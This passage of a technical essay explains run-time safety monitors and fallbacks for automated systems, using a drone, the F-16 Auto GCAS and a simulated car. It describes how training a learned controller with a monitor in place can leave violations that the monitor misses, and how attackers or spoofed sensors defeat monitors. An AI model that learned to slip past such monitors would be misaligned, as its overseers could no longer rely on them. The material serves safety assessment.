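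"Treat people fairly" is even harder to check. People disagree about what fairness requires, so engineers must first choose a definition. Suppose they decide that two customers who differ only in where they live should receive the same service. If the drone company refuses an order from a poor district, the record contains the refusal and perhaps a reason, such as strong wind, but not what the company would have done with the same order from a rich district in the same wind. The refusal violates the requirement only if the company would have accepted that second order, so the record alone can't establish a violation.

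A monitor could instead compare many orders, say 500 from each district, and raise an alarm if the shares refused differ by more than five percentage points. This needs only a finite record, and the program could be very simple. But even if the company refuses one order in ten on average in both districts, chance alone will produce a larger difference in nearly one comparison in 100. A real difference might also have an innocent cause, such as taller buildings in one district. Equal shares prove little either, because the company could refuse the wrong customers equally often in both districts. Engineers might well show that such a monitor is fault-free, but they would still have to argue separately that its alarms are good evidence of unfairness.

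## The safe fallback and the cost of false alarms

The product result assumes that every detected violation is harmless, which is true only if the fallback brings the machine to a safe state in time. The drone's fallback can fail if it receives control too late or if the wind is too strong for it.

Let $q$ be the probability that the fallback fails when an alarm activates it. A violation becomes dangerous only if the monitor misses it or the fallback fails, so, leaving aside shared equipment,

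$$\text{rate of dangerous violations} \le f_A\,(p_B + q).$$

The autopilot breaks the requirement once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of containing a fault. If the fallback fails once in 100 uses, then

$$10^{-4} \times (10^{-3} + 10^{-2}) = 10^{-7} + 10^{-6} = 1.1 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}.$$

The fallback adds ten times as much to this rate as the monitor does. Proving the monitor fault-free would lower the total rate by only 9 per cent.

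Engineers can measure $q$ directly, because it is an ordinary probability of failure per use. About 300 successful trials in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is below one in 100. Such trials are practical for a drone, but they have to resemble the conditions in which the autopilot fails. A gale that pushes the drone towards the edge also makes it harder to stop, so trials in calm air would underestimate $q$.

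### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture includes a rule for when the monitor should switch control to the simpler controller. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, presents the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

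The rule depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. For the drone, a state consists of its position and velocity. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the system leaves this region, because after that even a faultless backup cannot prevent a violation. While the system stays inside the region, the complex controller may issue any command, and the monitor does not have to check whether it is sensible.

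Suppose the drone is flying straight at the edge of its block at 15 metres per second. The monitor and the switch need 0.3 seconds to detect the problem and act, including the wait for the next reading, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The drone then needs

$$15 \times 0.3 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The 50-metre margin leaves 23 metres to spare, but other conditions can use this up.

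| Speed | Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m/s² | 4 m |
| 15 m/s | 5 m/s² | 27 m |
| 15 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 49.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 46 m |
| 25 m/s | 5 m/s² | 70 m |

With normal braking, the margin is enough up to about 21 metres per second. The table also assumes a steady speed during the first 0.3 seconds, which is optimistic for an autopilot that has just failed. If the autopilot accelerated towards the edge at 5 m/s² during that time, the drone in the second row would need 32 metres.

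Designers need a proof that the backup can recover from every state in the region. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use a function of the system's state to show that a system under the backup's control never crosses from safe states into unsafe ones. The drone has a simple function of this kind. If it is $d$ metres from the edge, moving towards it at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $b$, let

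$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which is the distance that will remain when it has stopped. While the drone brakes, $d$ falls at the rate $v$ and $v$ falls at the rate $b$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{b}\,b = 0.$$

Since $h$ does not change, a drone that starts to brake while $h$ is positive stops before it reaches the edge. This proof covers every speed and distance, but only if the drone brakes at the rate $b$. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system behaves, so that a Simplex design may no longer work. For example, a cracked propeller could make the drone drift towards the edge and weaken its braking.

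A fixed margin also causes unnecessary interventions at low speed. At 5 metres per second the drone can stop in 4 metres, yet the monitor takes control at 50 metres. A margin that depended on speed would avoid many of these interventions, but the monitor would need to measure speed and do more arithmetic, which would create more opportunities for faults.

### A standard for aircraft

The American standards organisation ASTM describes such an arrangement in detail in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which it lists as the active edition. The standard is mainly for unmanned aircraft and uses the term run-time assurance. The arrangement has five kinds of component.

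| Component in F3269-21 | What it does | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft | Autopilot |
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and the recovery function use them | Checks on the satellite receiver's readings |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and chooses who controls the aircraft | Monitor |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the chosen source only | Switch to the motors |
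| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe after a switch | Fallback |

The input manager rejects impossible values, such as the "not a number" value that can make a carelessly written comparison give the wrong result. It also checks whether measurements are consistent with each other and with how the aircraft can move. If the drone's position jumped by 200 metres between two readings, the input manager could mark the new reading as invalid, which would make some errors of the shared receiver less dangerous. But the monitor and the fallback both get their data from the input manager, so a fault in it could make both fail. An assessor should therefore include faults in the input manager and the switch when estimating the monitor's probability of imperfection.

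The standard sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, which for the drone is the edge of the block. When it crosses the inner limit, the 50-metre line, the monitor switches to the recovery function. The recovery function may bring the aircraft back inside the inner limit, and the complex function can then resume control. It may instead hold the aircraft safely between the two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the arrangement has failed, even if the monitor raised its alarm on time.

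ASTM also requires designers to work out where the arrangement can protect the aircraft. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF}$ is the set in which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the arrangement covers only their overlap, $D_M \cap D_{RF}$. Over a lake, the drone's monitor still works, but a fallback that descends would put the drone in the water. Operators may use the arrangement only inside this overlap. Designers must also account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

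Designers should also prevent "chattering", or frequent switching between the complex function and the recovery function. If a faulty autopilot regained control after each recovery and headed for the edge again, the fallback would have to work every time. If the fallback fails once in 100 uses, the chance that it fails at least once in ten uses is nearly 10 per cent. The drone's monitor prevents chattering by keeping the alarm on once it has started.

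### How often a monitor raises false alarms

A monitor that is fault-free with respect to false alarms never raises one through its own fault. For the others, Littlewood and Rushby derive the bound

$$\text{rate of false alarms} \le M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}.$$

$P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms. $F_{B2}$ is the rate of false alarms from the monitor if it has such a fault, and $M_2$ is the rate of false alarms caused by equipment the monitor shares with the operational system.

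The operational system's failure rate does not appear in this bound. A missed violation requires both an autopilot failure and a monitor fault, but a faulty monitor can raise a false alarm in any hour of flight. The assessor also has to estimate $F_{B2}$, because assuming the worst about a faulty monitor, as in the bound on missed violations, would mean assuming an alarm that sounds all the time. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that realistic tests with no false alarms could support a value of around $10^{-3}$. They also treat beliefs about $F_{B2}$ and $P_{B2}$ as independent, although a badly run project could raise both.

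Suppose $F_{B2}$ is $10^{-3}$ per hour for the drone and $P_{B2}$ is $10^{-3}$, which gives $10^{-6}$ false alarms per hour. The shared receiver reports a badly wrong position once in 100,000 hours. If half of these errors wrongly place the drone near or beyond the edge, $M_2$ is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. The bound is then $6 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, mostly because of the receiver.

This figure leaves out needless interventions by a monitor working as designed, as on Flight 903. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) call these "nuisance activations". They use "erroneous activation" for an intervention that nobody could have predicted or that results from an anomaly such as a terrain map error.

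Nuisance activations may be much more common than false alarms from faults and shared equipment. If the autopilot would have turned back by itself after nine out of ten violations of the 50-metre margin, the monitor would intervene needlessly $9 \times 10^{-5}$ times per hour. This rate is fifteen times the bound on those false alarms, and only a better requirement would reduce it.

### Weighing missed violations against false alarms

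Littlewood and Rushby combine the two kinds of failure by giving each a cost. If $c_1$ is the cost of a missed violation and $c_2$ the cost of a false alarm, then

$$\text{risk per hour} \le c_1\,(M_1 + F_A\,P_{B1}) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_{B2}\,P_{B2}),$$

where $P_{B1}$ is the probability of a fault that can cause missed violations. The costs represent the worst consequences of each failure and can include money and reputation as well as injuries. Adding $q$ to $P_{B1}$ takes account of the fallback.

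Suppose an unstopped violation costs £1 million and a needless emergency landing costs £10,000. Without a monitor, the autopilot and the receiver together cause $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$ violations per hour, an expected cost of £101 per flying hour. With the monitor, shared equipment causes $10^{-6}$ dangerous violations per hour, and missed violations and fallback failures add $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$. The expected cost of these is £2.10 per flying hour, and false alarms add 6 pence.

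The formula leaves out the cost of landings after real violations, which adds £1. The monitor is still clearly worth having, because it would reduce the risk from about £10 to about £1.27 per hour even if nine out of ten violations would have caused no harm.

The result is different for a light aircraft with a single turbine engine and a monitor that shuts the engine down if it spins too fast. Suppose the engine's controller lets this happen once in ten million hours, at a cost of £20 million. A needless shutdown forces the pilot to land without power, at a cost of £5 million. The monitor is as good as the drone's. The calculation ignores shared equipment and assumes that a shutdown always stops the engine in time.

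| Risk per flying hour | Drone | Single engine |
|---|---|---|
| Without a monitor | £101 | £2.00 |
| With a monitor: dangerous violations | £2.10 | less than £0.01 |
| With a monitor: false alarms | £0.06 | £5.00 |
| With a monitor: total | £2.16 | about £5.00 |

The monitor prevents nearly all the dangerous overspeeds but makes the total risk two and a half times as high. The engine controller rarely fails, so the monitor has few overspeeds to prevent, and the needless shutdowns caused by false alarms are themselves dangerous. To avoid increasing the total risk, the monitor's probability of having a fault that causes false alarms would have to be below $4 \times 10^{-4}$.

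Littlewood and Rushby mention a $P_{B2}$ of $10^{-6}$ as the kind of claim assessors may need when false alarms have serious consequences. If tests show that even a faulty monitor would raise few false alarms, they would accept about $10^{-3}$. Designers can also reduce the consequences of false alarms. On the A340 that ran short of fuel in two tanks, an alarm about fuel distribution would only have prompted the pilots to start their usual troubleshooting, so an occasional false alarm would have done little harm.

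### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). Its monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and its fallback is an autopilot that pulls the aircraft up. ASTM F3269-21 uses this kind of system as a worked example. In a piloted aircraft, the complex function that the monitor supervises is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented.

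The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the system uses satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested it, the autopilot takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times normal gravity) until the aircraft is clear.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the three design priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, which is the system's main purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of Auto GCAS, explains why preventing collisions comes last. If such a system cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, it inhibits itself, because a recovery based on wrong readings could pull the aircraft into the ground.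 If it keeps interfering with normal flying, pilots switch it off and lose its protection. LeClair and colleagues report that pilots of small civil aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems prone to nuisance alerts.

With these priorities, the system misses more violations but raises fewer false alarms. If a collision happens while the system is inhibiting itself, it has missed a violation in the ordinary sense, even though it has followed its specification. An assessor who defines the requirement to exclude such cases can claim a lower probability of imperfection, but must then add the excluded collisions to the risk separately.

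A forceful recovery reduces nuisance activations because it can start later. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 130 metres of height before it is level if it pulls 5 g, and about 510 metres if it pulls 2 g. A system limited to 2 g would therefore have to intervene much higher, where a pilot might be flying low on purpose. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that pilots may consider a gentle recovery unnecessary, because they could have pulled up harder themselves.

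Civil autopilots generally stay below 2 g, but slower aircraft can turn more tightly. The FAA VAIL Project therefore describes versions for these aircraft that choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

### Collisions caused by the system

A system that takes control near the ground can also cause a crash. LeClair and colleagues measure its overall effect with a *risk ratio*, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions it was not designed to prevent, those it was designed to prevent but doesn't, and those it causes. A ratio above 1 means that the system causes more collisions than it prevents. Littlewood and Rushby's formula allows a similar comparison when a missed violation and a false alarm can both end in the same kind of crash.

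For small civil aircraft, LeClair and colleagues propose that nuisance activations should happen no more than once in 1,000 hours of cruising above mountains. They propose that erroneous activations that create a risk of collision should happen no more than once in 100,000 hours in cruise, and once in 10,000 hours near airports.

The cruise limit is not very strict. America's small civil aircraft had 0.98 fatal accidents of all kinds per 100,000 flying hours in 2019, so the proposal would allow dangerous activations about as often as fatal accidents already happen. The risk ratio could stay below 1 only if pilots overrode almost all of these activations. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to do this in daylight and clear weather, but in cloud a pilot has to compare several instruments before deciding that the system is wrong.

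Their test programme had 53 flights and 61.3 flying hours, far too few to show that an event happens less than once in 100,000 hours. They accept that flight tests and simulators alone are not enough, and recommend many simulated flights with randomly varied conditions.

### What the record of saves can show

According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's development tests ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 recoveries for a 2010 project. The Air Force began installing the system in 2014, and more than 600 F-16s had it by 2016. The system made its fourth confirmed save that year, according to *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016).

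AFRL later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The count predates the summer of 2022, and the system has remained in use since. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components in March 2026.

These saves are good evidence that the system is useful. According to AFRL, ground collisions had caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The FAA VAIL Project says the F-16 had no such accident in more than eight years after the system arrived. Some of the saved pilots might have recovered without help, but an unconscious pilot could not have.

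The saves are much weaker evidence of how often the system fails. Even if every save was a real demand and the system missed none, ten successes give only 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 26 per cent of demands. The 1,670 test recoveries would lower this bound to about 0.2 per cent, but only if they included each kind of emergency in the proportion in which it really occurs. Test pilots plan their dives, whereas a real emergency may combine an unusual attitude with an unknown error in the terrain map.

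Neither record sets a useful limit on the probability of imperfection, because a system with a rare fault would probably have produced the same results. It is also much harder to show that the monitor is fault-free than to show this for the drone's four comparisons, because the monitor has to predict a flight path and compare it with a terrain map. A count of saves leaves out false alarms, and it rises when pilots get into trouble more often, even if the system stays the same.

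Edwards AFB reports changes since 2010 to the system's predicted paths, recoveries and altitude buffers, meant to extend protection and reduce nuisance activations. Air Force Reserve Command says that a test team also tests fixes for problems found in service. The successes therefore come from several versions, and each version needs its own claim to be fault-free. If any of the problems could have made the system miss an impending collision, the version that had it was not fault-free, even if it had saved many pilots.

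### Systems that cannot simply stop

The F-16's fallback has to work for only a few seconds before the pilot takes over again. An airliner over an ocean may be three hours from the nearest runway, and its fallback would have to fly the aircraft all the way there and land it. If a fallback fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour and must work for $T$ hours, then

$$q = 1 - e^{-\lambda T} \approx \lambda T.$$

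With a failure rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour, a drone's fallback that needs one minute to land has a $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ chance of failing from this cause. At the same rate, an airliner's fallback that must work for three hours has a $3 \times 10^{-3}$ chance, 180 times as high. The airliner's fallback also has much more to do, so it is harder to keep simple.

An aircraft's duplicate systems can take over instead. Littlewood and Rushby explain that this redundancy is mainly for physical failures, although engineers are increasingly interested in using it for software faults. A duplicate that runs the same program would have the same software faults.

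A self-driving car can usually reach a safe place within minutes, but it has to drive there. Törngren and colleagues therefore designed their safety supervisor to observe the road, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out on its own. It must be able to choose, for example, between an emergency stop and pulling over. They want it to behave predictably and rely on explicit models, so that engineers can still assure its safety. They also require the car to move to a minimal risk condition if the supervisor fails, because the car would otherwise continue without protection. Similarly, the drone's autopilot should land it if the monitor stops working.

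Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a train that halts and goes out of service, from unsafe ones, such as a crash. Where some unsafe failures are acceptable, they recommend *resilience*, the ability to recover and adapt afterwards, for example by changing the signalling after a train crash. Relying on resilience can involve heavy losses, and they do not think it applies directly to systems whose failure would be irreversible or have very serious consequences for society. For those systems, they suggest using the same techniques to detect early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before development or use reaches a critical stage.

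## Supervised systems that adapt, and attackers who choose the inputs

Littlewood and Rushby derive the product result by assuming that someone who learns that the drone's monitor contains a fault has no reason to expect more or fewer violations from the autopilot. This assumption is reasonable if separate teams wrote the two programs and the violations come from gusts and bad routes. It may be false if the autopilot learned to fly with the monitor switched on, or if someone who knows about the monitor's fault is trying to exploit it.

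### Training with the monitor in place

Some control systems learn by trial and error. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, controls a simulated machine, and developers adjust the numbers to improve its score. A monitor is a convenient way to penalise dangerous behaviour because it already detects violations.

Suppose the drone company trains its autopilot with a penalty for every alarm. Before training, the autopilot breaks the 50-metre requirement once in 10,000 hours. Training removes 99 per cent of the violations that raise an alarm and has no effect on the others. The monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, and a faulty monitor would miss one violation in ten, perhaps those in one corner of the block.

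| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per hour if the monitor is fault-free | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Violations per hour if the monitor is faulty | $10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Share of violations that a faulty monitor catches | 90% | 8% |
| Average rate of missed violations per hour | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Product of average violation rate and $p_B$ | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-9}$ |

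Training does not affect the missed violations, but it lowers the product a hundredfold, to a tenth of the true rate. The product is no longer a bound, because the autopilot now breaks the requirement eleven times as often if the monitor is faulty. The company could still claim the old bound of $10^{-7}$, provided that training has not introduced new violations.

Counting alarms would not reveal the problem. After training, a fault-free monitor would raise 1 alarm in a million hours and a faulty one would raise 0.9. The company would have to compare the drone's true position with the map, which is easy in a simulator. It could also use the true position to set the penalties and leave the monitor out of the training. The autopilot would then also be penalized for the violations that the monitor misses.

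*Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Constraints* (2022) uses the term "hidden unsafe states" for dangerous conditions that a monitor's constraints do not cover. Its example is a controller that learns to balance a pendulum upright under an imperfect monitor. The paper proposes adding a second learning component that estimates the hidden unsafe states and marks the actions it classifies as unsafe. This may reduce missed violations, but it is hard to claim that a learned estimate is free of faults.

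### A simulated car and its monitor

Training the operational system can also make a monitor less effective if that system never learns about the alarms. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this with a simulated car. A single neural network drove the car. The monitor was a conventional program with its own LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The monitor tracked objects ahead and braked hard if the car came too close to one.

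Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 situations with four levels of traffic. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The table shows their results averaged over the four traffic levels.

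| Stage of training | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version of the network crashed 31 per cent less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 13 per cent more often. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and a larger share of those that remained were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. An assessor who assumed that the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes as it had with the second version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth, but the actual figure was 0.174.

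Terrosi and colleagues do not expect these numbers to apply to real cars. Even the fifth version crashed about once every 2.4 kilometres without the monitor. They tested only five stages of one network's training, so the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is. They present it as proof that the effect can happen, and conclude that people making a safety argument may not assume that it won't. They leave open whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make the effect worse.

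The experiment is consistent with the product result. The monitor missed at least a quarter of the crashes at every stage, so it was certainly faulty and $p_B = 1$. The bound is then the crash rate of the network alone, and the car with its monitor always stayed below that rate. Littlewood and Rushby's assumption that a faulty monitor catches nothing is conservative, but it keeps the bound valid when the monitor's success rate falls, because the bound doesn't depend on that rate.

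### Why the success rate belongs to the pair

The theory behind this effect is older than the experiment. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, consider a main program and a checker that examines its outputs. They define *coverage* as the share of the main program's failures that the checker detects. Coverage depends on the main program as well as the checker, although engineers often treat it as a property of the checker. If a new version of the main program responds differently to the same situation, the checker has different outputs to examine. In principle, a change to the main program can move coverage to any value between 0 and 1.

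A repair can therefore make the pair less safe. Suppose a mistake makes the autopilot drift slowly towards the edge, and the monitor always detects the drift. An engineer corrects the mistake but introduces a rarer one that the monitor cannot detect. The autopilot now fails less often, but more of its failures go unnoticed. According to Popov and Strigini, a change is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without introducing new ones. Retraining a neural network changes its behaviour in many situations at once, so its developers can hardly promise that retraining will introduce no new failures.

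A monitor's average coverage can mislead even when nothing has changed. Suppose the drone's monitor catches 90 per cent of violations in calm air but only 10 per cent in gusts, and that a tenth of flying time is gusty. An engineer who weights the two figures by flying time calculates coverage of 82 per cent. But if the autopilot breaks the requirement 100 times as often in gusts, about 92 per cent of its violations happen there, and the monitor catches only 17 per cent overall. The correct weights are the shares of violations that occur in calm air and in gusts, which each new version of the autopilot can change.

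Engineers sometimes estimate coverage by planting faults in a program and counting how many the checker detects. Popov and Strigini accept this method for faults caused by cosmic rays, because exposing a computer to stronger radiation of the same kind makes faults more frequent but gives no reason to expect a different mixture of them. Planted software mistakes, however, may be quite unlike real ones, and they doubt that tests using them can even establish which of two products has the better defences.

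### What to measure again after an update

After each update, engineers have to measure how often the new version breaks the safety requirement, using a record that does not depend on the monitor's alarms. They also have to test the new version, the monitor and the fallback together to find how often a violation becomes dangerous. For example, a new autopilot that flies at 25 metres per second needs 70 metres to stop, so it could cross the edge even if the monitor raised its alarm on time. If the safety case relies on the monitor's coverage, engineers have to measure that again too.

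*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures of a monitor: how much safety it adds, how much danger remains, and how much it reduces the system's normal performance. In the simulated car, the monitor prevented 0.45 crashes per kilometre at the second stage of training and 0.24 at the fifth, while the remaining crashes rose from 0.15 to 0.17. The third measure includes false alarms. Their rate doubled between the first and fifth stages when there were twice as many vehicles on the road.

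When the supervised system is updated, engineers can keep their existing estimate of the probability that the monitor contains a fault if the monitor is unchanged, the new version creates no situations outside the range for which they verified the monitor, and nobody used the monitor in training. This saves considerable work, because evidence about faults is hard to collect.

The other measurements take a long time. Even with ten test drones in the air day and night, the 10,000 hours needed to support the autopilot's failure rate would take six weeks, so a company that updated its autopilot every month would never finish testing a version before releasing the next. Terrosi and colleagues note that makers of self-driving cars collect data from their vehicles to keep improving the software. They have to update less often, rely more on simulation, or make claims that do not depend on the latest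 version's failure rate.

### Demands that an attacker chooses

An attacker may deliberately look for a situation in which both systems fail. The demands then depend on the monitor's faults, which the product result does not allow. For the pair of shutdown systems, the inequality before the independence step is

$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le p_B \times P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ is faulty}).$$

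For random demands, the last factor equals $p_A$. If B is faulty and an attacker can find and create a demand that defeats both systems, this factor rises towards 1 and the bound becomes

$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le p_B.$$

With $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is $10^{-2}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. This follows from Littlewood and Rushby's inequality, though they did not publish it. The bound is still an upper limit, because a fault in B may affect only demands that A handles correctly, or the attacker may never find a demand on which both fail.

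A few attacks are enough to spoil the original bound. If a share $g$ of demands comes from an attacker who can defeat both systems whenever B is faulty, then

$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le p_B\,\big[(1-g)\,p_A + g\big].$$

| Share of demands from the attacker | Bound |
|---|---|
| None | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1 in 100 | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1 in 10 | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
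| All | $1.0 \times 10^{-2}$ |

An assessor can hardly estimate $g$ from past records, because attackers choose when to attack and may wait until they have found a method that works. The small value of $p_A$ means that A rarely fails on ordinary demands, but someone looking for its failures may still find them easily.

Even with an attacker, the chance that the pair ever fails is at most $p_B$, and random demands may bring it close to that limit over a long service life. But an attacker can make the failure happen on the first demand and then repeat it. In a fleet of 500 drones with identical monitors, the same attack might work against all of them on the same day, before the operator could notice the first missed violation and ground the rest.

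People disagree about whether probabilities are useful against attackers. Shostack + Friends' *Reliability and Security* (2004) relays the view of Crispin Cowan, a security researcher, that redundancy can deal with random faults but that flaws exploited by attackers need other protection. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that a probabilistic approach is valid for security too, and that some basic insights from reliability carry over. Each view is partly right for a monitored system. Once someone chooses the inputs, the operational system's failure rate loses most of its value as evidence, but the probability that the monitor contains a fault is still as useful because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

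The probability that the monitor is fault-free may need a new estimate, however, because a claim that it is fault-free normally covers only the inputs that could arise in ordinary use, and an attacker may be able to send others. Suppose the receiver never produces the special value "not a number" in normal operation. A monitor that handles this value wrongly then counts as fault-free, but it becomes faulty if an attacker can make the receiver produce the value. The claim therefore has to cover every input that can physically reach the monitor, which is realistic for a monitor that makes four comparisons and stores one bit. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, by Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, also considers supply-chain risks. If someone alters the monitor before delivery, evidence about the original program no longer applies.

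### What a fault-free monitor still protects against

If the monitor is fault-free for every possible input, it does not matter whether the autopilot breaks the requirement because of a gust, a bad update or an attacker who has taken over the autopilot completely. The alarm sounds at the 50-metre line as long as the position readings are accurate and the autopilot cannot interfere with the monitor or the switch. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend guarded designs for AI because they think such designs can give strong assurance for a whole system with very few assumptions about the AI inside it.

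The fallback still has to work, and an attacker can trigger it more often. Suppose someone forces the autopilot towards the edge once in 1,000 hours, ten times as often as it would go there by itself. If the fallback fails once in 100 uses, dangerous violations happen at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, even with a fault-free monitor. The attacker could also choose a windy day, when the fallback is more likely to fail.

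False sensor data are a more serious problem. If an attacker broadcasts false satellite signals, the receiver may show the drone in the middle of its block when it is already over the approach path. The autopilot and the monitor then both use the wrong position, so the attack adds to $M_1$, the term for shared equipment, even if the monitor is fault-free.

For accidental receiver errors, $M_1$ was only $10^{-6}$ per hour, because nine out of ten were harmless. If attacks are as rare as those errors, at one in 100,000 hours, but attackers always choose a dangerous error, attacks add $10^{-5}$ per hour. This is 100 times the $10^{-7}$ that the product gives for the autopilot and the monitor, and no proof about the monitor's program can reduce it. Checks that reject sudden jumps in position help against accidental errors, but an attacker who knows about them may be able to avoid them.

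The monitor therefore needs a source of information that the same attack cannot falsify. Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor its own LiDAR and describe separate sensors as good practice. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) instead takes the same inputs as the component it supervises, so false data would reach both. A second satellite receiver would not help the drone much, since the same false signals could mislead it too. Radio beacons on the ground would force the attacker to falsify two kinds of signal at once. A camera that recognised landmarks would not depend on radio signals, but recognising a landmark takes far more than four comparisons, so the monitor would no longer be simple.

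## Monitors that rely on machine learning

Software that recognised landmarks in a camera's pictures would probably use machine learning. Its developers would train a neural network on many thousands of pictures, but they couldn't inspect the finished network to check that it recognises every landmark in fog, snow or low sun. An assessor could therefore hardly claim that the monitor is fault-free, even if the rest of it is simple.

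In their report on AI, revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems into two classes. An *assuredly guarded* system has a monitor that uses no machine learning, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. If they do this well enough to call the monitor possibly perfect, they can make very strong claims about the whole system. An *unassuredly guarded* system has a monitor that depends on machine learning, usually to perceive its surroundings.

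### Perception and action

Perception software turns sensor data into what Bloomfield and Rushby call a *local model*, a description of the machine's surroundings. For a self-driving car, this includes the road layout, the traffic signals and the positions of vehicles and pedestrians. Action software uses the local model to decide what to do.

A conventional program can check the action using the car's speed and the distance to a pedestrian. The arithmetic is the same kind used for the drone's stopping distance, and engineers can prove that a program does it correctly. But even a correct program can give the wrong answer if the local model is inaccurate.

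The drone's local model is a single position, which conventional navigation software can supply. The car's monitor has to find pedestrians, and nobody can write a formula that covers a child behind a parked van, a person in a wheelchair and someone pushing a bicycle. So developers train a network on examples and hope it also works on similar scenes.

Small changes in a picture can make such a network give a wrong answer. Bloomfield and Rushby mention small images that, when stuck to a traffic sign, make a network misread it. Methods that guarantee a network's resistance to such changes had so far worked only for relatively simple systems, not for a car's object detector. Even this guarantee would not be enough, because a network that resists small changes can still give the same wrong answer consistently.

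Bloomfield and Rushby list eight ways to arrange these parts. "Conventional" in the table means built and assured without machine learning.

| | Arrangement | What engineers can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perceives and acts, with no monitor | Nothing with assurance |
| 2 | As 1, plus a conventional backup with its own view of the world | Assured, if the backup covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
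| 3 | As 1, plus a conventional check on actions that uses the AI's local model | Not assured, even if the check is proven correct |
| 4 | 2 and 3 together | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |
| 5 | As 3, but the check has a local model from a different AI | Not assured |
| 6 | As 3, but different AI perception systems build one shared local model | Weakly assured |
| 7 | 2 and 6 together | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often than in 4 |
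| 8 | As 7, with several backups for different driving conditions | Assured, with less disruptive interventions |

Every strong claim in the table comes from a conventional backup that does not use the AI's local model. A proven check on actions is easy to overrate, because the proof does not cover a pedestrian who is missing from the local model. Using several perception systems helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that they fail independently. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and AI models often share errors.

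### The Uber collision

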